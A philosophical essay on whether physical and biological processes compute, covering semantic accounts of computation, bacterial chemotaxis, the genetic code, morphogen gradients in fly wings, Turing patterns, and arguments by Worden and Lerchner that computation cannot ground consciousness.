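A system's physical structure limits how people can interpret its states. Suppose a chip responds the same way to 0 and 2.5 volts but differently to 5 volts. People can call the 5-volt state either 1 or 0, but they can't group 2.5 volts with 5. Even so, Dewhurst accepts that nearly every physical system computes something from some perspective.

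Coelho Mollo thinks this last result comes from setting too low a standard for what counts as a perspective. On a "thin" conception, one person's interest is enough, so a lamp can compute a function that returns its input unchanged because somebody wants an example. A "thick" perspective includes the theories, methods and standards of a whole science. Physiologists learn little about digestion by treating it as computation, so from a thick perspective the stomach does not compute. Neuroscientists have reasons for saying what a visual circuit is supposed to do, so they can classify some of its outputs as errors.

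He then argues that perspectives cannot replace purposes. If a perspective reveals only causal structure that exists anyway, Dewhurst's view is the same as Chalmers's, and nothing ever computes incorrectly. If it also reveals real functions, the view is the same as the mechanistic account. If instead computing exists only from a perspective, computation cannot explain what minds are, because people need minds to take perspectives.

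Dewhurst can easily accept the comparison with Chalmers, because he already denies that machines miscompute. He also accepts that computing does not distinguish minds from other things. The argument is more effective against anyone who wants perspectives to settle what counts as an error. Coelho Mollo adds that philosophers should not rule out a computational theory of the mind on purely philosophical grounds when it has done so well in science. Schweizer would say that describing brains as computers is useful without being true. Coelho Mollo's best reply is to ask why the description is so useful if nothing in the brain corresponds to it.

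### Shagrir's semantic view

Shagrir's semantic account puts representation where Piccinini puts purpose, so stomachs and hurricanes do not compute because their states stand for nothing.

His main argument uses a device with two inputs and one output, each of which can be at low, medium or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

| Inputs, in either order → output | L and M = 0, H = 1 | L = 0, M and H = 1 |
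|---|---|---|
| L, L → L | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| L, M → M | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| L, H → M | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| M, M → M | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| M, H → M | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| H, H → H | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The middle column is AND and the right-hand column is OR. In the earlier case of a gate that computes either function, people swapped the labels on the same two groups of voltages. Here the groups differ, so it is harder to say that AND and OR are two names for one structure.

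Shagrir argues that what the voltages represent determines which grouping counts. If L and M both stand for apples and H stands for oranges, the device computes AND. If someone moves it to a place where M stands for oranges too, it computes OR, though nothing inside it has changed. Replacing apples with pears throughout would make no difference, because all that matters is which voltages represent the same thing.

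There is an old dispute about whether, when a toad snaps at a fly, the signal in its brain represents an insect, food or a small dark moving spot. If any signal that represents one of these also represents the other two, Shagrir can group the toad's signals without settling the dispute.

Dewhurst could reply that the device has three kinds of digit and computes a function on three values, so we don't need to choose a grouping. A defender of the wide version can also choose between the groupings by appealing to the circuit's job, whether or not its states represent anything. Suppose a similar circuit evolved in an animal, with its output connected to a muscle. If only H makes the muscle contract, and contracting at those moments helped the animal's ancestors, then M belongs with L.

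Shagrir answers that the relevant job is itself to represent something. Finding where a row of numbers changes sign helps an animal survive only because it helps the animal find the edges of objects. It can do this because the calculation mirrors something outside the animal, where brightness tends to change steeply between one object and the next. The argument is persuasive for vision but less so for the muscle, where a useful movement at the right time may be all there is to explain.

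Michael Rescorla objects that some machines compute without representing anything. His example is a vending machine that takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins, keeps track of what the customer has paid, and releases a Coke and any change. Shagrir agrees that the machine implements an automaton but says that it no more computes than a stomach does. Many people would hesitate to say that an old machine with levers computes, but fewer would hesitate if a chip did the counting. Shagrir would presumably say that the chip's states represent amounts of money. But the levers go through the same steps for the same reason, so it is hard to see why their states would not represent money too.

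The states of a laptop may get their meanings from the people who program and use it, but most philosophers think that brain states do not need an outside interpreter to have meaning. Shagrir allows several sources of meaning. A brain state might represent something because that thing regularly causes it, or because evolution or learning gave it the function of indicating that thing. If evolved function is the right explanation, natural computing still requires purpose, because purpose is part of what makes a state represent something.

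Defenders of the strict version often fail to separate the condition that a computer's states must have an interpretation from the condition that somebody must supply it. Shagrir agrees that the states must have meaning but denies that brains need an interpreter to supply it. To resist him, a defender would have to argue that nothing in a brain has meaning of its own. Searle can't argue this, because he counts people's beliefs as intrinsic to them. He would have to say that conscious thoughts can have meaning without an interpreter but that the unconscious stages of vision can't.

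## Cells and embryos: whether biological development computes

An embryo lays out an animal's body before the animal has eyes, a brain or anything else that could interpret a signal. If this process computes, and computing requires a purpose, the purpose must come from evolution or from the organism's own goals. Since the 1960s, biologists have described development as running a program. Some have also asked the separate question of whether people could compute an animal from its egg.

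### Whether the egg is computable

In a 1994 recording, Web of Stories' *Are organisms computable by their DNA?*, the biologist Sydney Brenner recalled telling a meeting in London that people would one day be able to compute a mouse from its DNA sequence alone. He corrected this by adding that they would also need "some initial conditions". Wolpert and Lewis (1975), in *Towards a theory of development*, similarly wrote that a theory of development would let people compute the adult from the genetic information in the egg. In 1994, Lewis Wolpert asked whether someone with a total description of a fertilised egg could predict how the embryo would develop, in a passage that Biasuz, Leggio and colleagues quote in *The "computable egg"*.

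If people can compute how an embryo develops, that shows only that they can simulate the process, as with the falling stone. The Simons Foundation's *Computing the Egg* (2020) lists a comet's path among the things people can already compute, but few people would conclude from this that comets calculate.

Brenner wanted more than a prediction, so he preferred to look for the algorithm by which a mouse is built. He contrasted this with the approach of an imagined physicist who explains limbs with a "general appendage equation", into which one could put different numbers to get feathered wings or scaly feet. However, even a program that followed an embryo cell by cell would only simulate the embryo.

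Wolpert and Lewis also proposed treating cells as automata and ignoring molecular details. They argued that cells can do only a limited number of things and affect one another through simple signals. If a cell's next step depends on which signal it receives and not on the substance that carries the signal, development shares a feature with computing that a comet's path lacks.

### How a cell's position affects what it becomes

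In the patch of tissue that will become a fruit fly's wing, a stripe of cells makes a protein called Dpp, which spreads outwards and becomes scarcer with distance. The concentration of Dpp controls where certain genes switch on, and these genes determine where the wing's veins form (Sanchez Bosch, Ziukaite and colleagues, 2017, *Dpp controls growth and patterning in Drosophila wing precursors*). Biologists call a substance that works this way a morphogen.

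As a made-up example, suppose the concentration halves every five cells, gene A switches on above 40 units, and gene B switches on above 15.

| Distance from the stripe | Concentration | Gene A | Gene B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cells | 100 | on | on |
| 5 cells | 50 | on | on |
| 10 cells | 25 | off | on |
| 15 cells | 12.5 | off | off |

Cells that began alike now form three bands. Wolpert compared this to the problem of making a French flag from a row of identical cells, each of which has to turn blue, white or red. His *Pattern Formation in Biological Development* (1978) describes cells as learning where they are and then interpreting that information. One could also describe the same events as chemistry, in which Dpp binds to receptors and the cell's genes respond.

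Real concentrations fluctuate, so a cell that responds only to its own surroundings may switch on the wrong genes. Zhang, Mateu Hoyos and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlocal decoding of positional and correlational information during development*, treat the cell's task as the statistical problem of inferring its position from noisy readings. Specifying a cell's exact position in a row of 100 takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information. Zhang and colleagues show that cells could reduce their errors by averaging their neighbours' readings and by dividing each reading by the total for the whole tissue.

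They also describe a chemical network that could do both. One substance spreads a short way, so that its level n₁ follows a local average of the morphogen. Another spreads much further, and its level n₂ follows the average over a large area. The cells make an output substance at a rate proportional to n₁, and break it down at a rate proportional to n₂ times the amount g already there. The amount therefore changes at the rate

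a·n₁ − b·n₂·g,

where a and b are constants. It stops changing when g = (a/b)(n₁/n₂), so the output settles at a level proportional to n₁ divided by n₂. If one embryo happens to have 20 per cent more of the morphogen everywhere, n₁ and n₂ both rise by 20 per cent and g stays the same.

This network is a theoretical proof of principle. Zhang and colleagues did not find it in an embryo. It also raises the same difficulty as the falling stone. The chemistry reliably produces a ratio, just as the time a stone takes to fall is reliably proportional to the square root of the distance, but something more is needed to make the process a calculation.

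### Signals and the substances that carry them

Horsman, Kendon and colleagues (2017), in *Abstraction and Representation in Living Organisms*, look for that extra element in the way living things use substances as signals. They start from AR theory, which holds that computing requires a representational entity to encode and decode. A student can explain what she is using a calculator for, but a bacterium can't, and biologists who describe a bacterium as computing may only be making themselves its users "through the back door". Horsman and colleagues therefore ask whether an organism can contain its own representational entity. They call any computation by such an organism intrinsic computation.

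Their criterion is whether a different physical carrier could have led to the same result. This is possible when the process depends on a signal, which another substance could deliver, but not when it depends on a particular substance. For example, a bell, a siren or a flashing light can get people out of a burning building, but putting out the fire takes something that cools or smothers it.

This is close to medium independence, which Piccinini also requires for computing. But Horsman and colleagues don't think an arbitrary carrier is enough to establish representation, and say biologists must also examine how the particular pathway works. That caution is necessary because lightning, a dropped cigarette and a spark from a train can all start the same forest fire without any of them being a signal.

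### How bacteria find food

*Escherichia coli* swims with flagella, which work like propellers. The bacterium moves forward when they turn anticlockwise, and tumbles to face a random new direction when they turn clockwise. Horsman and colleagues describe how proteins connect this movement to food outside the cell, a process called chemotaxis.

1. Receptors in the cell's membrane respond to nutrients such as sugars and amino acids. A linking protein, CheW, connects them to another protein, CheA.
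2. When the nutrient level falls, CheA attaches a phosphate group to a protein called CheY.
3. CheY moves through the cell and binds to the flagellar motor. If enough of it binds, the motor reverses and the bacterium tumbles.
4. CheA also attaches phosphate to a protein called CheB, which takes methyl groups off the receptors and so makes them less able to activate CheA. This happens more slowly, so the state of the receptors reflects the average of recent conditions.

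The last step works as a memory, so the bacterium's behaviour depends on how the current nutrient level compares with the recent average. If the level is now 8 units and the recent average was 10, the bacterium is heading away from food and will tend to tumble. If the recent average was 6, conditions are improving and it will tend to keep going.

Other bacteria use versions of the same system differently. *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* responds to acids such as acetate and has extra receptors that monitor nutrients inside the cell. Some species use the system to respond to light or oxygen, or to control when they form a biofilm. In *Bacillus subtilis*, CheY with phosphate attached promotes smooth swimming instead of tumbling.

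*Bacillus* is the best evidence that the carrier is arbitrary, because adding phosphate to CheY has the opposite effect there from the one it has in *E. coli*. A logic gate's high voltage can likewise stand for either 1 or 0, but an observer has to choose which, whereas the rest of the cell determines what the change to CheY leads to. Horsman and colleagues mislabel the signal that CheY carries in their diagram of *E. coli* as "Food!", although by their own description CheY receives its phosphate when food is declining. The label would suit *Bacillus* better. If the reading were entirely up to observers, this could not be a mistake. Searle could answer that it is an ordinary mistake about chemistry, and that there is no further fact about what the signal means.

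Horsman and colleagues show only that the system involves signalling, although they introduce it as a clear example of computation. In AR theory, signalling is the special case of computing in which the output is the same as the input. They leave open how much processing a signal must undergo before a system counts as computing in the full sense. The comparison with recent conditions is a better candidate for full computing than the relay from receptor to motor, because it combines two quantities into a result that differs from both.

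### The bacterium as its own user

Stepney and Kendon go further and conclude that the bacterium computes. They treat the whole bacterium as the representational entity and the pathway inside it as its computer. In their simplified version, food at the front produces one chemical, and the pathway turns this into a second chemical at the rear, which switches on the motor. The bacterium's problem is to move towards any food, and its movement is the solution.

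Stepney and Kendon also use the distinction between correcting a theory and correcting a device as a test for computing. When a computing process doesn't match the model, the process should change rather than the model. If the second chemical fails to bind to the motor, for example, they write that "the bacterial line needs to evolve another chemical".

Engineers hold a device to a standard, but nobody does this with a bacterium. Bacteria that swim the wrong way find less food and leave fewer descendants. Anyone who says that they *need* a better chemical assumes that the pathway is supposed to get them to food, and that purpose most obviously comes from evolution or the bacterium's own survival. The test therefore works only if the wide version is right about purposes.

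People can also engineer bacteria to act as logic devices, and encode the inputs and decode the outputs themselves. Stepney and Kendon call this extrinsic computing. The person is the representational entity and the bacterium is only the computer, so nobody has to show that the bacterium represents anything for itself.

### The genetic code

To make a protein, a cell first copies a stretch of DNA into RNA. Small molecules called tRNAs then match the copy to amino acids. One end of a tRNA binds to a codon, a group of three RNA letters, and the other end carries an amino acid. There are 64 codons but only 20 amino acids and a "stop" signal, so most amino acids have more than one codon.

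Horsman and colleagues find several kinds of arbitrariness in the genetic code. The codon TGA usually means "stop", but in the mitochondria of vertebrates it specifies the amino acid tryptophan. Biologists have altered the code in living cells to add an extra amino acid. In principle, they could change every tRNA and rewrite the DNA to match, and the cell would still make the same proteins.

What a strand specifies also depends on where the cell starts to read it. The sequence GATGGCAAG can be divided in three ways.

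| Starting point | Complete codons | Amino acids |
|---|---|---|
| First letter | GAT, GGC, AAG | aspartic acid, glycine, lysine |
| Second letter | ATG, GCA | methionine, alanine |
| Third letter | TGG, CAA | tryptophan, glutamine |

Some viruses make different proteins from the same DNA in this way. As with CheY, the molecule determines the reading only in combination with the cell's machinery.

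This makes a good case for signalling but a weaker one for computing. The product is not arbitrary, since an enzyme needs the right amino acids to do its job. Horsman and colleagues accept this, and point out that the output of chemotaxis is also physical. But CheY only controls the motor, whereas a tRNA both matches the codon and delivers the amino acid. In this respect, translation is more like a cylinder lock than an electronic lock with a separate chip.

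### Photosynthesis

When light strikes a leaf, it excites electrons in the light-harvesting molecules. This excitation, called an exciton, passes from molecule to molecule until it reaches a reaction centre, where the plant stores the energy in chemical form. Physicists have modelled this movement as a quantum walk. Quantum computers can use such walks to find the shortest path between two points, so some researchers concluded that the exciton computes the shortest path to the reaction centre.

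Horsman and colleagues reject the claim that photosynthesis by itself is computation. The leaf needs the energy to arrive, but nothing in it encodes or uses information about the route. Physicists can describe the exciton as solving a problem, but the process would work the same way without their description. Photosynthesis could be part of a computation if engineers built a plant into a larger device and used the exciton's path to encode something else.

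Horsman and colleagues also admit that a different energy carrier could do the exciton's job, which shows why the possibility of a substitute is not enough by itself. Any substitute for the exciton would have to bring energy, because the reaction centre uses energy. A substitute for CheY would only have to reverse the motor at the right times, because the motor has its own energy supply.

This still doesn't separate CheY from the spark that starts a forest fire, since the trees supply their own fuel too. The natural way to distinguish them is by function. CheY helps the bacterium survive by making its movement depend on food, whereas it is not a forest's function to catch fire when lightning strikes. The arbitrary-carrier criterion therefore works best with a theory of function, though Horsman and colleagues present it without one.

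### Replacing the signal in a fly's wing

Biologists have used the fruit fly's wing to try something very close to the test of Horsman and colleagues, whose examples do not include embryos. For *Patterning and growth control in vivo by an engineered GFP gradient* (2020), researchers used green fluorescent protein (GFP), which normally has no effect on the fly's cells. They modified the receptors for Dpp by attaching small antibody fragments that bind GFP, so that a gradient of GFP could act on those receptors in place of a gradient of Dpp.

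Another team did something similar with cells in laboratory dishes. According to UCSF's *Engineered Developmental Signals Could Illuminate Regenerative Medicine* (2020), cells normally do not respond at all to green fluorescent protein (GFP). After the team gave them suitable receptors, GFP from a group of cells at one end of the dish produced patterns of gene activity in the others. *Engineering synthetic morphogen systems that can program multicellular patterning* (2020) reports that these patterns resembled natural ones.

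Evolution has also changed which genes do a particular job in development. In fruit flies, a gene called *bicoid* helps to determine which end of the embryo becomes the head. *Embryo polarity in moth flies and mosquitoes relies on distinct old genes* identifies unrelated genes that do this job in other flies, including *odd-paired* in moth flies and *pangolin* in *Anopheles* mosquitoes.

However, only some substances will work. The Francis Crick Institute's *A synthetic morphogen reveals principles of tissue patterning* explains that GFP at first failed to build up where the gradient should form, presumably because it leaked into the larva's blood, so the researchers had to add a protein to hold it in the tissue. Even then, *Dally is not essential for Dpp spreading or internalization* notes, GFP did not fully make up for the loss of Dpp, though adding further binding proteins improved the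 results. These difficulties do not show that Dpp itself matters, because computers also need suitable materials. A material that leaked charge, for example, would make a poor memory.

The gradient therefore seems to qualify as a signal about position under Horsman and colleagues' criterion. The GFP experiments did not themselves reach this conclusion; they investigated what a gradient needs in order to form. The gradient also explains only part of the wing's pattern. *Asymmetric requirement of Dpp/BMP morphogen dispersal in the Drosophila wing disc* reports that the front part of the wing largely develops its pattern even when Dpp cannot spread.

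Whether the cells compute depends on how much processing computation requires. A cell that switches a gene on above a threshold does about as much processing as a simple thermostat, and Coelho Mollo counts it against a definition of computation if thermostats satisfy it. The averaging and arithmetic division that Zhang and colleagues describe would be better candidates for computation, if embryos turn out to do them.

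Brückner and Tkačik (2025), in *Marr's three levels for embryonic development*, defend the broader idea that patterning is information processing. They apply David Marr's method of asking what problem a system solves, by what algorithm, and with what materials. For an embryo, the problem is to turn similar cells into a reproducible pattern despite noise. They identify this problem by asking what development evolved to do, so their approach assumes the kind of purpose the wide version requires. They add that evolution may not have found the best solution, and that biologists have to test whether it did in each case.

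### Patterns without a source

Some patterns form without a stripe of cells releasing a signal. In *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis* (1952), Alan Turing showed that two substances can create a pattern in an almost uniform tissue if they react with each other and spread at different rates.

Two neighbouring cells are enough to show how this works. Let X and Y be the amounts of the two substances in a cell. Reactions change X at the rate 5X − 6Y + 1 and Y at the rate 6X − 7Y + 1. If both cells contain exactly 1 unit of each substance, both rates are zero and the amounts stay constant. Suppose that by chance the first cell contains 1.06 units of X and 1.02 of Y, while the second contains 0.94 and 0.98. X passes between the cells at a rate of 0.5 times the difference in its amounts, and Y, which spreads faster, at 4.5 times the difference.

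| In the first cell | Gain from reactions | Loss to the second cell | Net rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.18 | 0.06 | +0.12 |
| Y | 0.22 | 0.18 | +0.04 |

The first cell already had more of both substances and gains still more, while the second cell loses the same amounts, so the small difference between them grows. If the cells were sealed off from each other, the difference would eventually disappear. In a larger tissue, the same process can produce spots or stripes.

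Rorot (2022), in *Counting with Cilia*, argues that the development of an animal's shape can be computation on the mechanistic account. One might object that differential equations already explain such processes, so there is no need to mention computing. Rorot replies that scientists describe analogue computers with differential equations too. This answers the objection, but differential equations also describe falling stones, so Rorot also needs to require that the mechanism has the function of processing information.

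Rorot rejects AR theory's requirement that someone encode and decode, and uses a very broad notion of information, in which any process with a property that can vary carries some. On this account, all sensing counts as computing. Unlike Piccinini, Rorot also allows computations that depend on the physical medium. Because the other requirements are so easy to meet, what counts as computing depends almost entirely on function. A cell that merely senses the acidity around it would then be a computer, which seems too broad.

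Turing patterns are a difficult case even for someone who accepts that evolution can give a mechanism a function. A leopard's spots help to hide it, and any pair of substances with suitable reaction and diffusion rates could determine which cells make dark pigment. But the process starts from chance fluctuations, and the exact position of each spot doesn't matter to the leopard. Brückner and Tkačik note that patterns of this kind need to be reproducible only statistically, for example in their typical spacing. A leopard with badly spaced spots might have a faulty mechanism, but it is hard to say what input the mechanism has handled incorrectly. The same reactions in a laboratory dish would have no function unless somebody gave them one.

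### One process with several readers

Dpp affects growth as well as veins. Sanchez Bosch and colleagues found that a low, uniform level of Dpp was enough for the wing to grow but not to form its pattern. Growth therefore depends on whether Dpp stays above a threshold, while the pattern depends on how the level varies from place to place.

Bongard and Levin (2023), in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, use the term "polycomputing" for one material providing the results of several computations in the same place at the same time. They require that the material evolved or was designed to produce these results, and that other parts or devices can use them. One of their examples of a biological structure with several functions is a spider's web, which catches prey and picks up sounds.

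This suggests a different answer to the question of whether a logic gate computes AND or OR. Suppose a gate in an animal gives a high output only when both inputs are high. One muscle contracts when the output is high, so it responds to AND. Another contracts when the output is low, which happens when at least one input is low. For the second muscle, low counts as 1 and the gate computes OR. The correct reading depends on the muscle, and no person has to supply it.

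Bongard and Levin describe their view as observer-dependent. They hold that anything is a computer to the extent that treating it as one helps an observer predict and control it better than other metaphors do. This sounds like Searle's view or Dewhurst's explanatory perspectives, but they also say that a living thing polycomputes even if nobody outside is observing it, because its own parts act as observers. Scientists test a computational description by whether it leads to successful experiments, while the test for a part of an organism is whether responding in a certain way helps the organism survive and reproduce.

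The second test does not depend on anyone's point of view. It is very close to the wide version's idea of function, and calling a muscle an "observer" adds little to saying that it responds usefully. Bongard and Levin also say that *all* scientific concepts are metaphors. If so, "computing" depends on observers only in the sense that "pumping" does, and Searle's contrast between the two disappears.

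### The cell as a computer and the genetic program

The idea of a genetic program offered a solution to an old dispute about where an animal's form comes from. Preformationists thought the form was there from the start. In 1694, Nicolaas Hartsoeker published a picture of a tiny man inside a sperm (*Theories of Biological Development*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022). Defenders of epigenesis thought that form appears gradually in material that began without it. If parents pass on a program, the egg contains a recipe for the animal from the beginning, but the form itself can still appear gradually.

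Danchin (2008), in *Bacteria as computers making computers*, treats the cell literally as a computer. A computer's program is separate from the machine that runs it, and Danchin sees the same separation between a cell's genome and the machinery that expresses it. Viruses support the comparison, since a virus is like a piece of program that needs a host cell's machinery to multiply. Danchin admits one large difference, which is that cells can make copies of themselves and computers cannot yet do so.

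Danchin also writes that the genetic program is "not a programme with an aim" and works because "it cannot do otherwise". The second claim is also true of a falling stone, so a defender of the teleological account has to ask what Danchin is denying. Danchin may mean only that nobody planned the genome, which is consistent with the wide version of the account. But if Danchin means that genes have no functions, then the cell does not compute on either version, even if it resembles a computer.

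In 2000, John Maynard Smith and Peter Godfrey-Smith debated a related question, in what sense genes carry information. Maynard Smith argued that they carry it because natural selection shaped them to have certain effects. A stretch of DNA has its sequence because it specifies a particular protein, whereas a black cloud is a sign of rain but isn't black for that reason. Godfrey-Smith accepted that genes code for the order of amino acids in proteins, but argued that they don't code in the same way for anything further, such as a wing. Once the cell has made a protein, the protein folds and reacts like any other chemical.

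Godfrey-Smith's point implies that even if translating the genetic code were a computation, an embryo need not grow by running a program written in its DNA. Brenner's correction about initial conditions supports the same conclusion. In fruit flies, for example, the mother supplies the egg with the RNA that marks the head end before the embryo's own genes become active.

Some embryologists have objected that organisation can come only from existing organisation. In 1968, Paul Weiss proposed testing this by taking an organised system apart into a disorderly heap and seeing whether it reassembled itself. An egg would fail, even though the heap would contain all its DNA. This shows that DNA alone does not make an animal, but it does not rule out a program, because a laptop, which does run programs, would fail too.

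### What the strict and wide versions imply

| Process | Strict version | Wide version |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* finding food | Does not compute, unless the bacterium counts as an agent | Computes, if comparing present and past levels is enough processing |
| Translation of the genetic code | Does not compute | Doubtful, because its function is to make proteins out of particular materials |
| Photosynthesis | Does not compute | Does not compute, because its function is to deliver energy |
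| Cells responding to Dpp in a fly's wing | Do not compute | Compute, if responding to thresholds is enough processing |
| Turing patterns in an animal's coat | Do not compute | Doubtful, because it is unclear what counts as an input |
| An engineered bacterium that someone uses as a logic device | Computes | Computes |

The first row depends on what counts as an agent. Stepney and Kendon count a bacterium as its own representational entity, but Fletcher's stricter requirements would exclude it. Searle accepts that animals such as beavers can impose functions on objects, but a beaver plausibly wants its dam, and it is hard to believe that a bacterium wants anything. Calling the bacterium an agent just because its pathway helps it survive would remove the difference between the strict version and the wide one.

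The wide version has a different problem: it does not specify how much processing is enough. Evolved function can explain why a pathway is supposed to respond to food or to position, but many things have the function of responding to something, including the pupil of an eye and leaves that close at night. A defender could require the pathway to combine several inputs or keep a record of earlier ones, which would include chemotaxis but exclude a single threshold. That requirement is reasonable, but it depends on how the pathway processes its signals rather than on its function.

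If responding to position counts as computing, the engineered wing is awkward for the strict version. The researchers designed the GFP system, whereas the Dpp system evolved, so the strict version seems to imply that cells responding to GFP compute while cells responding to Dpp in another fly do not, even when the same genes switch on in the same places. A defender can reply that the researchers were studying how gradients form and never meant the cells to compute anything. That reply would not work if engineers used the same method to grow tissue for a patient and designed its cells to determine their positions from a gradient. The process they specified would be much the same as the one that already takes place in an embryo.

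## Brains, artificial systems and consciousness

A person with toothache is in pain whether or not anyone else describes her that way. Some defenders of the strict version use this fact in a two-premise argument against computational functionalism, the theory that a being is conscious if and only if it performs the right kind of computation. "Conscious" here means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that person or animal.

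1. Whether a being is conscious does not depend on an outside interpreter.
2. What a physical system computes does depend on an outside interpreter.
3. So being conscious cannot consist in computing something.

Suppose feeling pain consisted in computing AND. The gate that fits both AND and OR would then be in pain under one engineer's labels but not under another's, and someone could end the pain by relabelling a diagram. The same problem seems to arise for more complicated computations.

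The conclusion follows from the premises, so opponents have to reject one of them. Illusionists, who think that consciousness as people usually conceive of it is an illusion, can reject the first. Most opponents reject the second. Chalmers and other structural theorists say that a system has the same causal organisation however we label its states. Defenders of the wide version say that evolution gave brains their purpose, so brains don't need a user to provide one. Horsman and colleagues agree that something must encode and decode, but deny that it has to be outside the system.

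### Worden's decoding argument

Worden (2025), in *Computers, meaning, and consciousness*, starts by comparing computers to books. A printed sentence about a fluttering flag consists only of ink shapes, and readers must know the language to learn what it is about. A running computer likewise contains only voltages and currents. Someone has to interpret the voltages as bits, the bits as numbers, the numbers as solutions to equations, and the equations as descriptions of a physical situation to find out what the computer is doing.

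Worden imagines two physically identical computers whose users interpret the same bits differently. Users of the first computer read a pattern of bits as N, while users of the second read it as 10 to the power N. When the first adds 2 and 3 to get 5, the second goes through the same voltages but multiplies 100 by 1,000 to get 100,000.

Worden sets out the argument about brains in six steps.

1. Consciousness arises from physical events in the brain.
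2. It contains information about the outside world that is not in code.
3. All the information in a brain is in code, as patterns of nerve cells firing.
4. Decoding this information takes further information, like the key to a cipher.
5. The key is not in the brain.
6. There is no good way to get the key from anywhere else.

In the third step, Worden supposes that the brain is only a computer and concludes that it then could not be conscious of a coffee cup or anything else. Since people plainly are conscious of such things, Worden argues, the brain must contain something besides a computer. Worden concludes by the same reasoning that artificial intelligence is not conscious.

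Worden considers whether a law of nature linking brain events to experiences could supply the key. The known laws are short enough to print on a T-shirt, but the key to a human brain would be enormous, and scientists could adjust a law that long to fit any evidence. This is a good objection to a law that lists what each cell's firing means. But a short law could still give each brain a different key. For example, the law could be that a cell's firing is about whatever it normally helps the animal respond to. That law may be false, but it is short enough to avoid Worden's objection.

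### What the robot's motors decode

Worden illustrates the argument with a floor-cleaning robot. As it moves around a room, it bumps into three obstacles, A, B and C, and builds a digital map in memory so that it can later steer around them. Someone who examined only the memory could not tell which memory locations concerned A, or how they encoded it. Worden concludes that the computer cannot be aware of A, because it "does not know which bits to look at".

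But Worden allows that there are two ways to decode the map. If the robot breaks down, its designers can probe the memory using what they know about the code. While the robot is working, its motors and steering decode the information about A whenever they keep the robot from hitting A.

Worden replies that the motors, like the designers, are outside the computer, but the motors are still inside the robot. If one memory location makes the wheels turn just before the robot reaches obstacle A, and another does so just before it reaches obstacle B, then the memory's connections to the wheels determine which location concerns which obstacle, and nobody has to consult the designers.

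Worden makes a similar point about animals, building on Stepney and Kendon's example of a bacterium. An animal's sense organs encode what is around it and its muscles decode the results, so its body is the representational entity for its brain. In that case, an animal needs no interpreter outside itself, and the second premise of the argument from interpretation is false for animals. It is also false for the robot, unless the robot's motors count as decoders only because engineers chose them.

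Worden argues in defence that decoding information into actions is not the decoding that conscious experience requires. This argument has some merit, because a person lying still can be aware of a coffee cup while none of her muscles is responding to it. Pointing out that the same brain activity would guide her hand if she reached for the cup would explain only what the activity is about, not why she experiences anything. Similarly, the robot's memory may be about A without the robot being aware of A.

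However, the robot then lacks experience, not an interpreter, so the concession means that the argument fails as an argument from interpretation. Worden has to rely on the second step, which is a claim about consciousness rather than computing: that the information in consciousness is not in code.

Worden suggests that the brain might contain an analogue model of the space around it, in which neighbouring points represent neighbouring points in space, as in a photograph or a paper map. Such a model would need little or no decoding. A Bose–Einstein condensate, a rare state of matter in which many particles share one quantum state, might hold it. Worden presents this only as an idea to investigate, and it faces a version of the original problem. Worden describes the match between a model and its object in terms of topology, which studies the properties that shapes keep when they bend and stretch.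 A cup with a handle and a doughnut have the same topology, so something else would have to determine which of them the model represented. Even an exact copy of the cup's shape would not determine which particular cup it represented.

### The regress of interpreters

A computational functionalist might say that one part of the brain decodes the information in another. Worden answers that the information in the decoding part is also in code, so a third part would have to decode it, and so on without end.

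A similar regress threatens the strict version. Suppose a student reads 56 on a calculator, and her reading and understanding of the display is itself a computation in her brain. On the strict version, that computation also needs an interpreter. If a neuroscientist interprets her brain, someone must interpret the neuroscientist's brain. Nothing would ever compute, because each computation would depend on another that also needed an interpreter.

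Defenders of the strict version can stop the regress by denying that the student's understanding is a computation. Searle does this because he thinks that conscious thoughts have meaning without an interpreter. The regress therefore shows that one can't hold both that every computation needs an interpreter and that all interpreting is computing, but it doesn't refute the strict version. A computational functionalist will give up the first claim and Searle the second, and the regress gives no reason to prefer either choice.

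One can also stop Worden's regress by denying that decoding always produces another message. When the robot's memory makes its wheels turn, the result is movement, which needs no further decoding. Likewise, a later process in a brain could use the results of an earlier one by changing what the animal does or is ready to do. This answers the regress as far as meaning is concerned, but leaves open whether such processes involve any experience.

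### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, makes consciousness part of the definition of computing. Alexander Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but states that the paper does not necessarily reflect his employer's views. PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports that the paper had 28,304 downloads within six weeks.

Lerchner distinguishes two things that people often run together. A transistor can settle at a stable 5 volts by itself. Treating that voltage, along with a range of slightly different ones, as the symbol "1" is a further step, which he calls alphabetization. Only a "mapmaker" can take it, and he defines a mapmaker as an active agent that has experiences. Computational functionalists think that physics gives rise to computation, which then gives rise to consciousness. Lerchner reverses this order:

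physics → consciousness → concepts → computation.

On this view, computing could not produce the first conscious being, because there would have been nobody to make the symbols.

His main example is a device that steps through a fixed sequence of voltages. With one key for interpreting the voltages, the sequence stands for a melody. With others, it stands for the same melody backwards or for a stream of stock-market prices, and nothing in the voltages makes one key more correct than another.

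The example supports the claim that people choose what symbols stand for, but the reversed order needs more support than that. People had to be conscious before they could form the *concept* of digestion, yet animals were digesting food long before anyone had it. Lerchner needs to show that computing is different, and he does so largely by defining it as requiring a mapmaker's symbols. A computational functionalist can accept that definition and still say that consciousness depends on the causal organisation of the physical events, whether or not that organisation counts as computation.

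Lerchner's other argument is that pain plays no causal role in a computer that simulates it. A logic gate in such a computer switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts, and it would do the same if the symbols meant nothing. But a nerve cell also fires because its voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner can reply that pain in a living brain is a physical state, so it can be a cause. A computational functionalist will say the same of any system with the right organisation. The argument therefore does not distinguish brains from computers unless one already accepts that only the brain's physical states can be experiences.

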